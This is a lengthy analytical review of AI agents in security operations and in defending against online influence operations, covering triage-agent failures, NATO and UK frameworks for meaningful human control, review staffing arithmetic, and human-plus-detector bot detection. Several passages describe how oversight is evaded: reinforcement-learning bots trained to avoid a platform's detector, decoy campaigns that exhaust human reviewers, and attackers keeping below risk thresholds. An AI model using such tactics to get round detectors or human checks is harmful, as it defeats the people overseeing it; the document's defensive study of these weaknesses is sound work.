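Triage is an obvious job for AI, but wrongly dismissing an alert is dangerous because nobody may look at it again. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs of AI agent on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The agents tended to close an alert when their searches found nothing, although they may have looked in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own work made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but made 79 correct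 ones wrong.

The researchers then built AIDA, a system that splits the job among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, a third challenges the proposal and a fourth judges the dispute. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs.

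That is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it appears. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the sample's 225 attack alerts and none of its harmless ones. An instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how agents go wrong than of how AIDA would perform in a working centre, where attacks are much rarer.

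**Investigation** is more evenly shared. The Companion can look things up but cannot change anything in the centre's systems, and an analyst closes every ticket and is responsible for the result. Banstola and colleagues compared the Companion's drafts with the final reports that six analysts filed on 108 tickets. Analysts kept at least some of the draft's text in 91% of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. They deleted the Companion's proposed action on 34 tickets.

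Local knowledge explains some of the difference. The Companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 concerned the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which students at this university often set up. The analysts knew this, but the Companion could not look it up. The figures don't measure accuracy, since the analysts had read the draft before reaching their own verdicts. The Companion saved its heaviest users an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, though that estimate relies on analysts' own reports of how long the work takes by hand.

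Analysts elsewhere also use AI more to understand information than to make decisions. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a ten-month study of 45 analysts who used GPT-4 mainly to interpret commands, scripts and system data.

People disagree most about automating responses. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Most liked AI for reports and summaries but rejected it for core security decisions. One analyst thought automated responses were too risky, while another thought delay was the greater risk and said that accidentally locking someone's account was "not a big deal" because an administrator could unlock it the next day. The prototype in *AgentSOC* (2026) ranks possible responses by risk and requires human approval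 for the high-risk ones.

Most centres seem to have settled near that middle course. In a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 70% of respondents let AI act with human approval and 14% let it take some actions alone. According to Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, 9% of threat analysts, who are closest to the work, said that AI could act alone in their centre, compared with 18% of executives.

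Many security operations centres also use AI without a plan for it. In a survey of 444 practitioners for SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of centres used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had built it into a defined workflow. Research rarely covers people and AI adapting to each other. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only 7 did so, while 55 automated the screening of alerts and 25 gave analysts extra information. Only nine of the 87 used real alert data or a working centre. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions where security is critical.

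### What carries over to influence defence

Influence defenders can borrow much of this by sorting cases into tiers, giving investigating agents read-only access, and asking for evidence in a form that an analyst can check quickly. They can also expect AI to miss local context. For example, someone who knows a country's politics may recognise at once that a suspicious burst of identical posts came from a football club's fans.

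The biggest difference between malware and influence operations is what makes them hostile. A program that steals passwords is malware whoever runs it, and an analyst can often establish what it does by examining it. A post that calls the mayor a liar may come from an angry resident or from a foreign operator who has copied the resident's words exactly, so the analyst has to find out who posted it and whether they are hiding their identity.

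Cyber defence also has grey areas, because many alerts concern people's behaviour rather than a program's. The Companion's and the analysts' assessments directly contradicted each other on seven tickets, and Banstola and colleagues considered six of those judgement calls. When in doubt, a security centre can usually err on the side of caution, because it is protecting its own organisation's systems and has authority over them. Influence defenders who err on the side of caution, however, restrict the speech of members of the public.

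Mistakes are also harder to undo. An employee locked out of an account loses a morning's work, but a user locked out the day before an election loses the chance to post before the vote, even if the account is restored a week later.

In cyber defence, AIDA requires strong evidence before it dismisses an alert, because a missed attack does more harm than an extra check. A defender against influence operations needs strong evidence both to dismiss a case and to punish an account. Many cases will meet neither standard, and a person will have to decide whether to keep investigating or leave the account alone. People may therefore have to handle a larger share of cases than they do in cyber defence.

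### The defender's functions and their risks

At their 2024 workshop in Adelaide, van Diggelen and colleagues worked out what an attacking team does and what a defending team has to do. The defending team's overall aim is to keep the information on social media sound, and they put four functions under that aim.

Like attackers, defenders must build an organisation with trained staff, AI systems, a strategy and some form of quality control. They must also form coalitions, because they depend on other government bodies, citizens and foreign partners for information and trust.

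Shaping means making the environment harder to exploit before an attack. Defenders regulate platforms, gather intelligence about hostile groups and the people and events those groups might use, and teach people to recognise manipulation. They need public support for this, because a badly received correction can strengthen the false belief it was meant to remove.

Deterring means threatening retaliation, either a cyberattack or an influence campaign of the defender's own.

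Defenders first detect hostile posts, accounts or whole campaigns. They can then slow the spread of the material or offer a different version of events. They can label or remove posts, ban or punish the people behind them, and reward users who post corrections.

The workshop also led to a table of ethical risks, which this is a condensed version of:

| What defenders do | Risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
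| Detect hostile posts and users | High | Wrongly labelling innocent people, especially in vulnerable groups |
| Ban or punish users, take down posts | High | Unjustly restricting their speech |
| Deter through counter-attack | High | Breaching the principles that protect civilians in war |
| Dampen the spread, offer another narrative | Medium | Bias against vulnerable groups |
| Reward good behaviour | Medium | Bias in favour of privileged groups |
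| Educate users | Medium | Manipulating them |
| Gather counter-intelligence | Medium | Invading citizens' privacy |
| Control what platforms allow | Medium | Giving regulators too much power |

Van Diggelen and colleagues offer these ratings as first ideas for discussion. The categories loosely follow the European Union's AI Act but have no legal force. The researchers advise relying on the medium-risk measures where possible and banning users or removing content only when absolutely necessary.

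That advice is sensible, but the two groups are not independent. A team can't slow the spread of hostile posts without first detecting them, so a biased detector affects the milder measure too. Dampening may also be harder to contest than a ban, because users may never learn that fewer people are seeing their posts.

The rating for counter-attack is the most debatable. Van Diggelen and colleagues rate manipulative content as an extreme risk when attackers make it, partly because it targets whole populations without distinguishing soldiers from civilians. They rate a defender's counter-campaign one step lower because its purpose is to deter, but the civilians who receive it would probably not notice any difference from an attacker's campaign.

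The table rates each function without regard to who performs it, but it can help with that choice. AI could draft teaching material or look for signs of a new campaign with fairly light supervision, if people check its output before acting on it. Decisions that silence someone need a person with time to examine the case. Van Diggelen and colleagues give several reasons for this. Such decisions involve moral trade-offs, and AI is poor at considering the wider context. If a machine wrongly silences a whistleblower, it may be unclear who is accountable. A minority group may also be unable to escape an algorithm that repeatedly misjudges it.

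### Decision support and teaming

Decision support, where AI advises and a person decides, makes it clear who is responsible. But the AI's selection of cases can skew even careful decisions. If a system examines posts in one language more closely than posts in another, an analyst who judges each recommendation on its merits will still produce a biased set of decisions.

Explanations can help, but only if they make the analyst think. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that an AI system should encourage people to question its advice rather than just persuade them that it is right. For a suspicious account, the system could show the best evidence that the account is genuine next to the evidence that it is fake.

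Teaming lets people and AI systems change roles as needed. During a quiet week, analysts might investigate some cases from scratch without seeing the AI's opinion. On election night, they might leave most of the sorting to the AI and concentrate on the few cases that could affect the vote. This spreads the workload and keeps analysts familiar with the whole job, so they can better judge when to trust the AI.

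Flexible roles make it harder to assign responsibility. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) notes that once work can move between people and machines, someone has to decide which of them has authority over it. Suppose the AI takes over sorting one evening because the queue is too long, then dismisses the account that started a false story about closed polling stations. The analyst on duty never saw the account, and the engineer who set the threshold had gone home. A team that wants flexible roles should decide beforehand what triggers a handover, which decisions must stay with people, and who is responsible for the rest.

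The university's Companion allowed some teaming. Analysts could rewrite its instructions, give it missing facts and have it investigate further. They tried different instructions on nine of the 108 tickets and started again in a new session on 14. But analysts always made the final decision, so it was clear who was responsible.

### Which people should hold control

Saying that a human decides does not specify which human. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that whoever directs these systems has power over social media users, and that the defence will only work if users accept those people. They suggest that direction could come from a public body that openly represents an elected government, a process that lets users shape how the AI behaves, leaders of online communities, or some mixture.

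Each option has a problem. A government may have a stake in the argument it is policing, most obviously during an election. Community leaders know their members and can often tell a joke from a threat, but they may be partisan, and nobody outside the community chose them. If users vote on the rules, an influence operation can use fake accounts to vote.

Dividing the powers among several groups could limit these problems. An elected parliament could set the rules, community members could advise on context, trained analysts could decide individual cases, and an independent body could hear appeals. This would be slower and cost more than leaving everything to a platform's own staff, and van Diggelen and colleagues are clear that AI does not remove the need for a large human workforce.

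### What a smaller review team gives up

How much human judgement a team can use depends partly on how many cases it has and how long each takes to review. Suppose a platform's detectors flag 600 accounts a day and an analyst needs four minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours. If each analyst can do five hours of careful review a day, the team needs eight analysts.

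Now suppose 120 of the 600 cases are high-risk because they could end in a ban, a takedown or a public accusation. Analysts review all 120. AI handles the other 480, closing each one or slowing the spread of the account's posts, and analysts check a random 5% of its decisions.

| | Review everything | Review high-risk cases, audit the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that people review | 600 | 120 + 24 = 144 |
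| Review time | 40 hours | 9.6 hours |
| Analysts needed | 8 | 2 |
| Cases that nobody reviews | 0 | 456 |

The second design needs six fewer analysts and leaves 456 cases a day to the AI alone. If the AI gets 5% of the 480 low-risk cases wrong, it makes 24 mistakes a day. The audit will find about one of them on an average day, and none on nearly 30% of days. Over a month, the audit gives a fair estimate of the AI's error rate, but it doesn't help most of the people the AI was wrong about.

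Audits are least likely to catch the AI's mistakes about small groups. If the AI misjudges five genuine accounts a day from one minority-language community, a day's audit has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and an analyst who doesn't read the language might still miss the mistake. The team could improve those odds by checking more cases from groups where it expects the AI to do badly.

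The design also depends on the AI sorting cases correctly. If it labels a hostile network "low-risk", the analysts will probably never see it, and attackers who work out the threshold can try to stay below it. The staffing estimate may also be too low, because high-risk cases are likely to be the difficult ones. If they take ten minutes each, the team needs five analysts instead of two.

Under full review, each of the eight analysts would have to judge 75 accounts a day, most of them routine, and might start approving whatever the AI suggests. The extra six analysts would then add little judgement to the decisions.

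The team could also employ between two and eight analysts. With the original four-minute reviews, a third analyst would let it audit 105 low-risk cases a day, or about 22% of them, instead of 24. The chance that a day's audit includes at least one of the five misjudged accounts would rise from 23% to about 71%.

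## What defence frameworks require of human-machine teams

A military unit that defends against influence operations can draw on plenty of official guidance about working with AI, but most of it was written with weapons or air operations in mind, and little of it is binding.

Much of this guidance relies on the idea of meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, credit the campaign group Article 36 with popularising it. Its opposite is nominal control, where an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, but gives them too little time, understanding or power to change the outcome. That person may still take the blame when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that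 absorbs a crash.

### NATO's research on human control

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) runs numbered projects under its Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel. HFM-247 studied how people and autonomous systems can adjust their collaboration while they work. HFM-322 was a workshop on meaningful human control, and HFM-330 was a four-year project on how engineers and commanders could put it into practice.

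HFM-330's working description is that people have control when they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, whether to get an effect they want or prevent one they don't. The group built on six dimensions from an earlier NATO team: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Each is a matter of degree. For example, an analyst who can only approve or reject a takedown has less freedom of choice than one who can also label the posts or ask for more evidence.

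NATO released the final report of its HFM-330 group on 14 January 2026. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), the group concluded that human control depends on a system of people, procedures and technology and needs attention throughout an AI system's life. The report lists 17 possible approaches, from design practices to staff training, and includes a "holistic bowtie model" of how they interact across individual systems, organisations and societies. Nordic Defence Sector adds that the group sees no universal solution and hopes its list will lead to further research. A unit should therefore treat the approaches as candidates to try out.

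An influence-defence unit that followed this advice would have to specify what analysts need before it bought a tool, test whether real analysts could control it, train them, set limits for each mission and review what happened afterwards. Adding an "approve" button would not be enough. The unit would also have to repeat some of these steps whenever the tool changed. If a supplier retrains a detector in March, analysts who learned to use it in January may no longer be able to predict what it will flag, even though their screens look the same.

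Boardman and McNeish also warn that people can control each system separately and still lose control of the combination. Suppose one team supervises a detector, another a tool that ranks its results, and a third an AI agent that drafts takedown requests. The detector wrongly flags a regional slang word as a sign of coordination. The third team sees only a well-written request with a high score, so it has no reason to check how the detector interpreted the slang.

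### Human control in a disinformation warning system

NATO's HFM-377 symposium on human control in information warfare drew 180 people from 28 countries. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare* summarises the discussions. Participants wanted defenders to pay more attention to an operation's effects than to whether its messages were true, and wanted governments to treat access to social media data as a security matter. They also called for robust ways to measure human control, without which a unit can't show that it has control.

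Van Diggelen and colleagues presented their model of two opposing teams at the symposium. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, Kosack and Krüger worked out a narrower problem, where people should intervene in a Disinformation Monitoring and Alert System that exists only as a concept. Its software would tag posts, articles and videos that looked like disinformation about chosen subjects, such as an election. It would then collect background data, including where and when accounts posted, and compare the results with a stored pattern of what a campaign looks like. A match would trigger an alert, and authorities outside the system would decide how to respond.

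Kosack and Krüger would let software do the tagging and data collection alone. They want people to control the pattern matching and the decision to raise an alert, because a fully automatic system would have two weaknesses. An attacker who worked out the pattern could stage decoy campaigns, which would take little effort because they would not need to persuade anyone, and enough false alarms would make the system useless. A system tuned to known adversaries would also tend to miss campaigns from other places. A person can judge whether a campaign is plausible enough to fool its audience, and can point the software at neglected regions. Human control would therefore protect the system from attack, in addition to any moral reason for having it.

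However, decoys also use up people's time. An analyst with five hours a day for 20 alerts can spend 15 minutes on each. If an attacker adds 40 decoys, that falls to five minutes, and the analyst who was meant to defeat the attack may start approving whatever the software suggests. Kosack and Krüger recognise this danger and want operators with expertise in international relations, daily briefings on current events and long experience of the system's weaknesses. Few units will have many such people to spare.

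Kosack and Krüger suggest that the system could also forward tagged items to platforms early, so that moderators could delete them. In their workflow, this would happen before anyone in the defending unit had judged whether a campaign existed. People in the unit would carefully control its alerts but have almost no control over the reports most likely to get somebody's post removed. A unit that adopted the design should also have a person check these reports before they are sent, or leave out the forwarding.

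### The case for speed

Military planners mostly want AI because it is fast. DefenseScoop (2025) describes the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and weapons from all the US services and their allies in one network and use AI to speed up command decisions. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, the US Air Force ran three trials in 2025 to see how much AI tools could help officers who manage air battles make faster and better decisions.

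Benjamin Jensen and Matthew Strohmeyer extended the argument to whole headquarters in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They argue that military staffs still follow a pattern from Napoleon's time and have become large and slow. AI agents could take over routine planning work, so a smaller staff could consider more options in less time. A smaller headquarters is also harder for an enemy to find and hit. Jensen and Strohmeyer compared three ways of organising such a staff and preferred an "adaptive" one, in which officers and AI agents revise the plan together as new information arrives.

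*Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level* (2025), by NATO's command-and-control centre (C2COE), NATO's air power centre and Sweden's defence research agency, had a similar aim. It drew on aviation, interviews with specialists and two cases: Project Maven, the US programme that uses AI to analyse surveillance imagery, and Delta, Ukraine's system for sharing a picture of the battlefield. C2COE then held a workshop and published *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), which lists culture, knowledge of the system, trust and training as essential, so a unit that followed it would budget for training as well as software.

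Speed matters in influence defence as well, because a correction about where to vote does little good after the polls close. But information operations reach civilians, and many of the posts that a defender might mistake for hostile ones are lawful speech. A few minutes' delay also does far less harm than it would in an air battle. If defenders had spotted the false accusations after Bondi Junction at the start, half an hour of careful human review would have taken less than 4% of the 14 hours the accusations lasted.

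The CSIS argument therefore applies well to an influence unit's staff work, such as translation, searches and briefings, because doing this work faster doesn't restrict anyone's speech. It applies much less well to takedowns, where the time saved is often time in which an analyst would have noticed a mistake.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs the use of autonomous weapons. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that it does not yet cover cognitive warfare, NATO's term for efforts to affect how people think, but they believe defenders can still take moral lessons from the law.

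The principle of distinction requires armed forces to tell combatants from civilians. This is hard to apply on social media, where almost everyone is a civilian, including most of the people who spread a hostile message. Even if an analyst shows that an account is fake, freedom of expression may protect what its genuine followers say, however wrong they are.

Weapons frameworks also assume that the people who decide on an attack control the weapon, but a military unit usually can't delete a post itself. It sends evidence to a platform, whose staff or software decides what to do. Even if the unit carefully reviews every account it reports, the platform's software could then remove a hundred similar accounts that no analyst has looked at. To keep control, the unit would need the platform to report what it removed and reverse mistakes, and no military chain of command can order a platform to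 do that.

Armies may lawfully use camouflage and decoys, but Van Diggelen and colleagues want defenders who educate the public to be completely open about who they are and what they intend, because hidden intent is part of what makes a message manipulative. They also expect some people to see an automated takedown as "machine oppression", so even a correct takedown could help the attacker if no human appeared to have made the decision.

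Other ideas from weapons control are also useful in defending against influence operations. Boardman and McNeish describe limits on when, where and how a system may act. For example, an influence unit could let software slow the spread of posts in one language until the polls close, but not delete any. Such limits reduce the harm from a mistake even if nobody notices it at the time.

### Competing accounts of meaningful human control

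By 2024 states had not agreed on a definition of human control, even for weapons. Boardman and McNeish list many rival terms, including "appropriate human judgment" and "sufficient human supervision", and cite the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, who thinks "human control" is too ambiguous a phrase to write into law.

The disagreements have practical consequences. Suppose a team lets software slow any account that mentions a false closing time for polling stations more than 20 times in an hour on election night. An officer who understands the rule approves it that afternoon, and nobody reviews individual cases.

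Kosack and Krüger would not call this meaningful control. They think the term only makes sense if a person is in the loop or on it, and they reject arrangements where people merely decide when and how to use a system. Boardman and McNeish are more permissive. They say live supervision is sometimes impossible, because events move too fast or there are too many systems to watch, and control in advance may then be the only kind available. But they require the planners to have allowed for the moral and legal problems that might arise. The afternoon's approval could therefore count if the team had thought through the likely exceptions.

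The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two different tests in 2018. "Tracing" requires that someone who understood the system can be held responsible for the result. The election rule passes, because the officer approved it knowingly. "Tracking" requires that the system respond to the reasons people have for using it. The rule could fail this test badly. An election official who replied to 30 voters with "No, the polls do not close at six" would mention the false time 30 times, so the software would slow the account the team most wanted people to see. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a framework for any kind of autonomous system, so influence defenders need not begin with one made for weapons.

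Other researchers prefer to focus on agency or trust. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) defines agency as the ability to make choices and act. It describes how working with AI spreads that ability between people and machines, sometimes leaving more of it with the machine. On this view, the team should also ask what the officer will do at the tenth election, when approving the rule has become routine. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, focus on trust because AI systems that interact with people no longer fit the old picture of a machine with a narrow task and a human supervisor.

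No single account covers everything. Tracking catches the mistake with the election official, which an approval record would miss. But an analyst working late at night would find it hard to answer the question "does the system respond to the right reasons?" The six NATO dimensions are easier to turn into checks, and HFM-330 has drafted example requirements from them, such as giving a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and act. Each project must replace the bracketed words with its own measurable figure.

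### A checklist for a takedown decision

The table below adapts the six dimensions to an analyst who is about to ask a platform to remove accounts.

| Dimension | What to check | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The analyst can choose a label, further investigation or no action as easily as a takedown | The screen offers only "approve" and "later" |
| Ability to change the outcome | The analyst can remove one account from the request and can withdraw the request | The software sends the whole list as a block |
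| Time | The analyst has as long per account as reviewers needed in testing | The deadline allows two minutes and reviewers needed five |
| Understanding of the situation | Someone knows the language and local politics and has looked for innocent explanations | Nobody has ruled out a genuine protest group |
| Understanding of the system | The analyst can see why the software flagged each account and what data it lacked | The software shows only a score |
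| Prediction | The team knows how the detector performs on this kind of account and what the platform will do with the request | Nobody has tested the detector in this language |

These dimensions concern an operator's power over a machine. They leave out the account's owner, so a takedown checklist needs three more entries: the law or platform rule the account has violated, the name of the person responsible for the request, and a way for the owner to contest it.

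Suppose software proposes removing 60 accounts that accuse a mayor of selling off the town's water. The platform needs the list in 90 minutes, and testing showed that a careful review takes five minutes per account, so the one analyst on duty has time to review only 18. She starts with those with the strongest evidence against them and finds that four belong to members of a local farmers' association.

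Under the checklist, she can ask for the removal of the other 14 if they pass every check. The remaining 42 fail only because there was no time to review them. If they contain genuine accounts at the same rate as the 18 she reviewed, about nine belong to real people, and the true number is probably higher because the evidence against them is weaker. If she had approved the whole list to meet the deadline, she would have asked the platform to silence about 13 residents just before a vote. Leaving the 42 alone is also risky, since most of them may well be hostile. She could ask the platform to label or slow them for a day while the unit finishes the review, though this would also affect some of the farmers.

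A decision can pass every check and still be wrong, since even an analyst with plenty of time and good information may misread a joke. Passing the checklist shows only that a person was in a position to decide. An organisation that fails it shouldn't describe the decision as human.

### Which documents bind and which only advise

The strongest obligations here apply to people who work for the UK Ministry of Defence. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, allows the level of control to vary with the context but says "the ability to exercise human judgement over their outcomes is essential". The ministry also wants a clear account of how people exercise control and where that control ends. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, turns the ministry's ethical principles into instructions. Its first part is a directive that staff must follow.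 It covers defence AI generally, including software unrelated to weapons.

The ministry's older concept note on human-machine teaming, JCN 1/18, has no such force. In 2018 it predicted that forces would have many more robots and AI systems, and argued that whoever combined people and machines best would have the advantage. An influence unit can take that as a reason to design the analysts' work and the software together, but the note predates the language models that both sides now use.

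In the United States, the Air Force Research Laboratory paid for the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021; final version 2022). The report is advice that the laboratory is not obliged to follow. Its expert committee warned that AI can fail abruptly in situations it was not prepared for, and proposed research on how people could notice and compensate. A unit countering influence operations would face such a situation whenever an attacker changed tactics.

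| Document | Force | Main purpose | What an influence unit would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Binding within the UK Ministry of Defence | Defence AI generally | Assess risks, test the tool and assign responsibility throughout its life |
| UK policy of 2022 | Ministry policy | Defence AI, with a separate statement on weapons | State how people control the tool and the limits of that control |
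| JCN 1/18 | Advice | Future armed forces | Design people's work and software together |
| HFM-330 report | Research advice | Military AI generally | Check human control from purchase to debrief |
| HFM-377 papers | Research advice | Information warfare | Decide which steps need a person |
| NATO C2COE studies | Advice | Military headquarters | Train staff and build their knowledge of the system |
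| National Academies report | Advice | US Air Force | Plan for AI failures in new situations |
| CSIS study | Advice | Military staffs | Speed up planning and briefings |

The HFM-377 papers fit influence work best but have some of the least authority. JSP 936 has authority, but a unit would have to work out what makes a takedown tool dependable. The weapons debate fits worst, because it deals with a few lethal decisions inside one chain of command.

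None of these documents binds a social media company. In the European Union, platforms have legal duties under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act has an article on human oversight of high-risk systems but exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's response framework for FIMI is more relevant, but it helps governments choose a response and gives no guidance on supervising software.

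A unit can still give advisory text some force by writing it into a contract. HFM-330 wrote its example requirements like engineering specifications, as things a system "shall" provide. If a unit replaces "[sufficient time]" with "five minutes per account" and tests for it before paying, the supplier must meet that figure. The unit would then have to hire enough analysts to spend five minutes on each account.

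## Finding suspect accounts with human reports and automated detectors

An analyst who spends five minutes on each account can review about 60 in five hours. The Moldovan Telegram data contain 30,297 accounts, so the analyst needs a way to select which ones to review. Users can report accounts that look suspicious, and automated detectors can score every account on a platform.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, compared people and detectors on the same bots and then combined their verdicts. They report that the combination did best. The improvement was small, though, and the highest F1 they report for a combined system cannot be right.

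### An experiment with bots that learn

The data came from an earlier experiment on DartPost, a research platform much like Twitter. Of the 305 accounts, 225 belonged to people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and 80 were bots. The bots belonged to four campaigns of 20, each promoting one opinion, such as that genetically modified food is safe or that the United States should tax large fortunes.

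An AI agent ran each campaign using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring the most reward. The agent gained reward when its bots attracted human followers and when the accounts around them moved towards the campaign's opinion, and lost reward when the platform's detector suspended a bot. It started with five active bots and 15 in reserve, and decided when each one should post, like, follow or do nothing. It had already been trained on simulated users.

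The bots therefore learned to evade one kind of software, a classifier based on features such as how often an account posts and how fast it gains followers. Their training did not penalise them for looking odd to a person.

The recruits had to use the platform for at least 30 minutes a day for five days and name suspected bots in a daily survey. Nobody told them whether they were right. Only 86 of the 225 took an active part, and 32 of those came every day.

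### What people caught

Participants reported 77 accounts, of which 42 were bots. They did not report the other 228, which included 38 bots. La Gatta and colleagues treat an unreported account as one that people judged genuine, but acknowledge that participants evaluated only some of the accounts.

La Gatta and colleagues found that accounts with one report were bots 47% of the time, accounts with two reports were bots 63% of the time, and six of the seven accounts with four reports were bots. Yet requiring more reports before flagging an account did not steadily improve precision, which peaked at 0.666 with three reports and fell to 0.608 with five. They call the number of reports a reliable though imperfect indicator in their results but an unreliable one in their conclusion.

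They did better by giving good reporters more weight. Each account a gets a score:

s(a) = Σ F1(i), summed over every person i who reported account a

The system flags the account if s(a) is at least 0.533, the average F1 score of all the reporters. A report from one average reporter is therefore enough to flag an account. If the only reports come from two weak reporters with F1 scores of 0.2 and 0.3, their scores add up to only 0.5, so the system does not flag the account.

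With this weighting, people's precision was 0.672 and their recall 0.513. Compared with flagging every account that anyone had reported, the printed scores imply that the weighting cleared 11 genuine accounts and lost one bot. (La Gatta and colleagues say that it got all 12 changes right, but then recall could not have fallen.)

The weights rely on hindsight, because the researchers calculated each person's F1 at the end of the experiment, using the true labels of the same accounts that the weighted reports then had to classify. A platform could instead audit its reporters, as La Gatta and colleagues suggest, but a reporter's accuracy on past bots will be a less exact guide to their accuracy on new ones.

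People showed no sign of learning. On the first day they made only five reports, all wrong, and from the second day their performance stayed about the same. But it is hard to learn in five days without feedback, and the result doesn't show how analysts would do if someone told them the outcome of each case.

Native English speakers had an F1 of 0.516 and other participants 0.153. This gap seems plausible, since the campaigns were in English and concerned American politics, and it supports having someone who knows the language and the country review each case. Other differences between groups are harder to believe. The 72 people with a master's degree or more scored 0.068, against 0.542 for the 14 without one. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that educated participants looked for stereotyped signs such as bad grammar. But 14 people is a very small sample, and the recruits were 84% male and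 mostly aged 25 to 34, so these results are a poor basis for choosing moderators.

Participants who liked and followed more bots were also better at identifying them. They may have learned from the contact, or they may have encountered more bots to report. The main text reports that people who received more likes from bots also did better, but the appendix attributes the same figures to people whom more bots followed.

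### How detectors' mistakes differ from people's

La Gatta and colleagues first tested the detectors without retraining them on newer bots. Most of the better detectors caught more bots than people did, but they also flagged far more genuine accounts. Mistral 24B, a language model, had a recall of 0.95 but a precision of only 0.513. One version of RFS, the type of classifier that had been used to police the platform, flagged every account.

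That version would be useless on a real platform, but it still scored an F1 of 0.678 in the test, well above people's 0.582. It scored this high because about half of the test accounts were bots, so even indiscriminate flagging was right half the time.

People and the main detectors agreed on 46.2% to 54.5% of accounts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0 to 0.089. La Gatta and colleagues conclude that people and software rely on different evidence and so complement each other.

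They may be right, but the detectors would also show near-zero agreement with people if they were guessing. Llama 3.1 70B, the language model that agreed with people most often, classified only 48.1% of accounts correctly at this stage. A detector that flags every account will have a kappa of 0 with anybody. Agreement would be more informative if measured after the detectors had learned to recognise these bots, but the paper gives no figure for that.

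La Gatta and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people's precision was typically below 0.5, experience of social media made them overconfident, and political bias affected which bots they noticed. Comparisons of automated detectors have found that they often classify the same accounts differently.

### Combining people and detectors

The researchers next fine-tuned the detectors by training them further on accounts from the experiment. They split the accounts into five parts and tested the detectors on each part in turn, after training them on the other four. Llama's F1 rose from 0.484 to 0.749, the highest of any single detector.

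They then tried seven ways of combining verdicts. Late fusion takes a weighted average of the detectors' probabilities that an account is a bot. The hybrid version adds human reports as another source. Suppose two detectors give an account probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, human reports give it 0.2, and the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The combined score is 0.36 + 0.20 + 0.04, or 0.60. The researchers tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the set that did best on data reserved for choosing them.

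Meta voting forms every possible subgroup of human and machine voters. It takes two verdicts from each subgroup, one by majority vote and one by averaging probabilities, and the final verdict is the majority of all these verdicts. With four detectors and a single pooled human vote, there would be 31 subgroups and 62 verdicts.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, weighted by skill | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 |
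| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 0.709 | 0.793 | 0.749 |
| Detectors only, late fusion | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 |
| People and detectors, late fusion | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 |
| People and detectors, meta voting | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.801 (as printed) |

The F1 printed for meta voting is impossible, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and can't be higher than their ordinary average, which here is 0.744. Averaging over the five parts of the data can't explain the figure, since the same limit applies within each part. If the printed precision and recall are correct, the F1 should be about 0.743, slightly worse than Llama alone. La Gatta and colleagues recommend that platforms adopt either meta voting or late fusion, but this error removes most of the case for meta voting.

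Hybrid late fusion then has the highest F1, but it beats Llama by only 0.012. It would miss about nine more of the 80 bots than Llama does, but its precision is much higher. A team might well accept that trade-off if its flags can lead to someone losing an account.

The human reports contributed even less. The printed scores for people and for both versions of late fusion are consistent with a test set of 80 bots and 86 genuine accounts, not the full 305. On that set, late fusion caught 54 bots with or without the human reports. Adding the reports reduced the number of genuine accounts wrongly flagged from 11 to eight. That reduction is useful, but a difference of three accounts in one experiment could easily be luck.

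Fine-tuning also requires somebody to have already labelled most of the accounts. La Gatta and colleagues point out that a platform could not have such labels before a campaign began. Their figures therefore apply to a later stage, when analysts have confirmed some of the bots and want to find the rest. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models might do better.

### Retraining detectors on human reports

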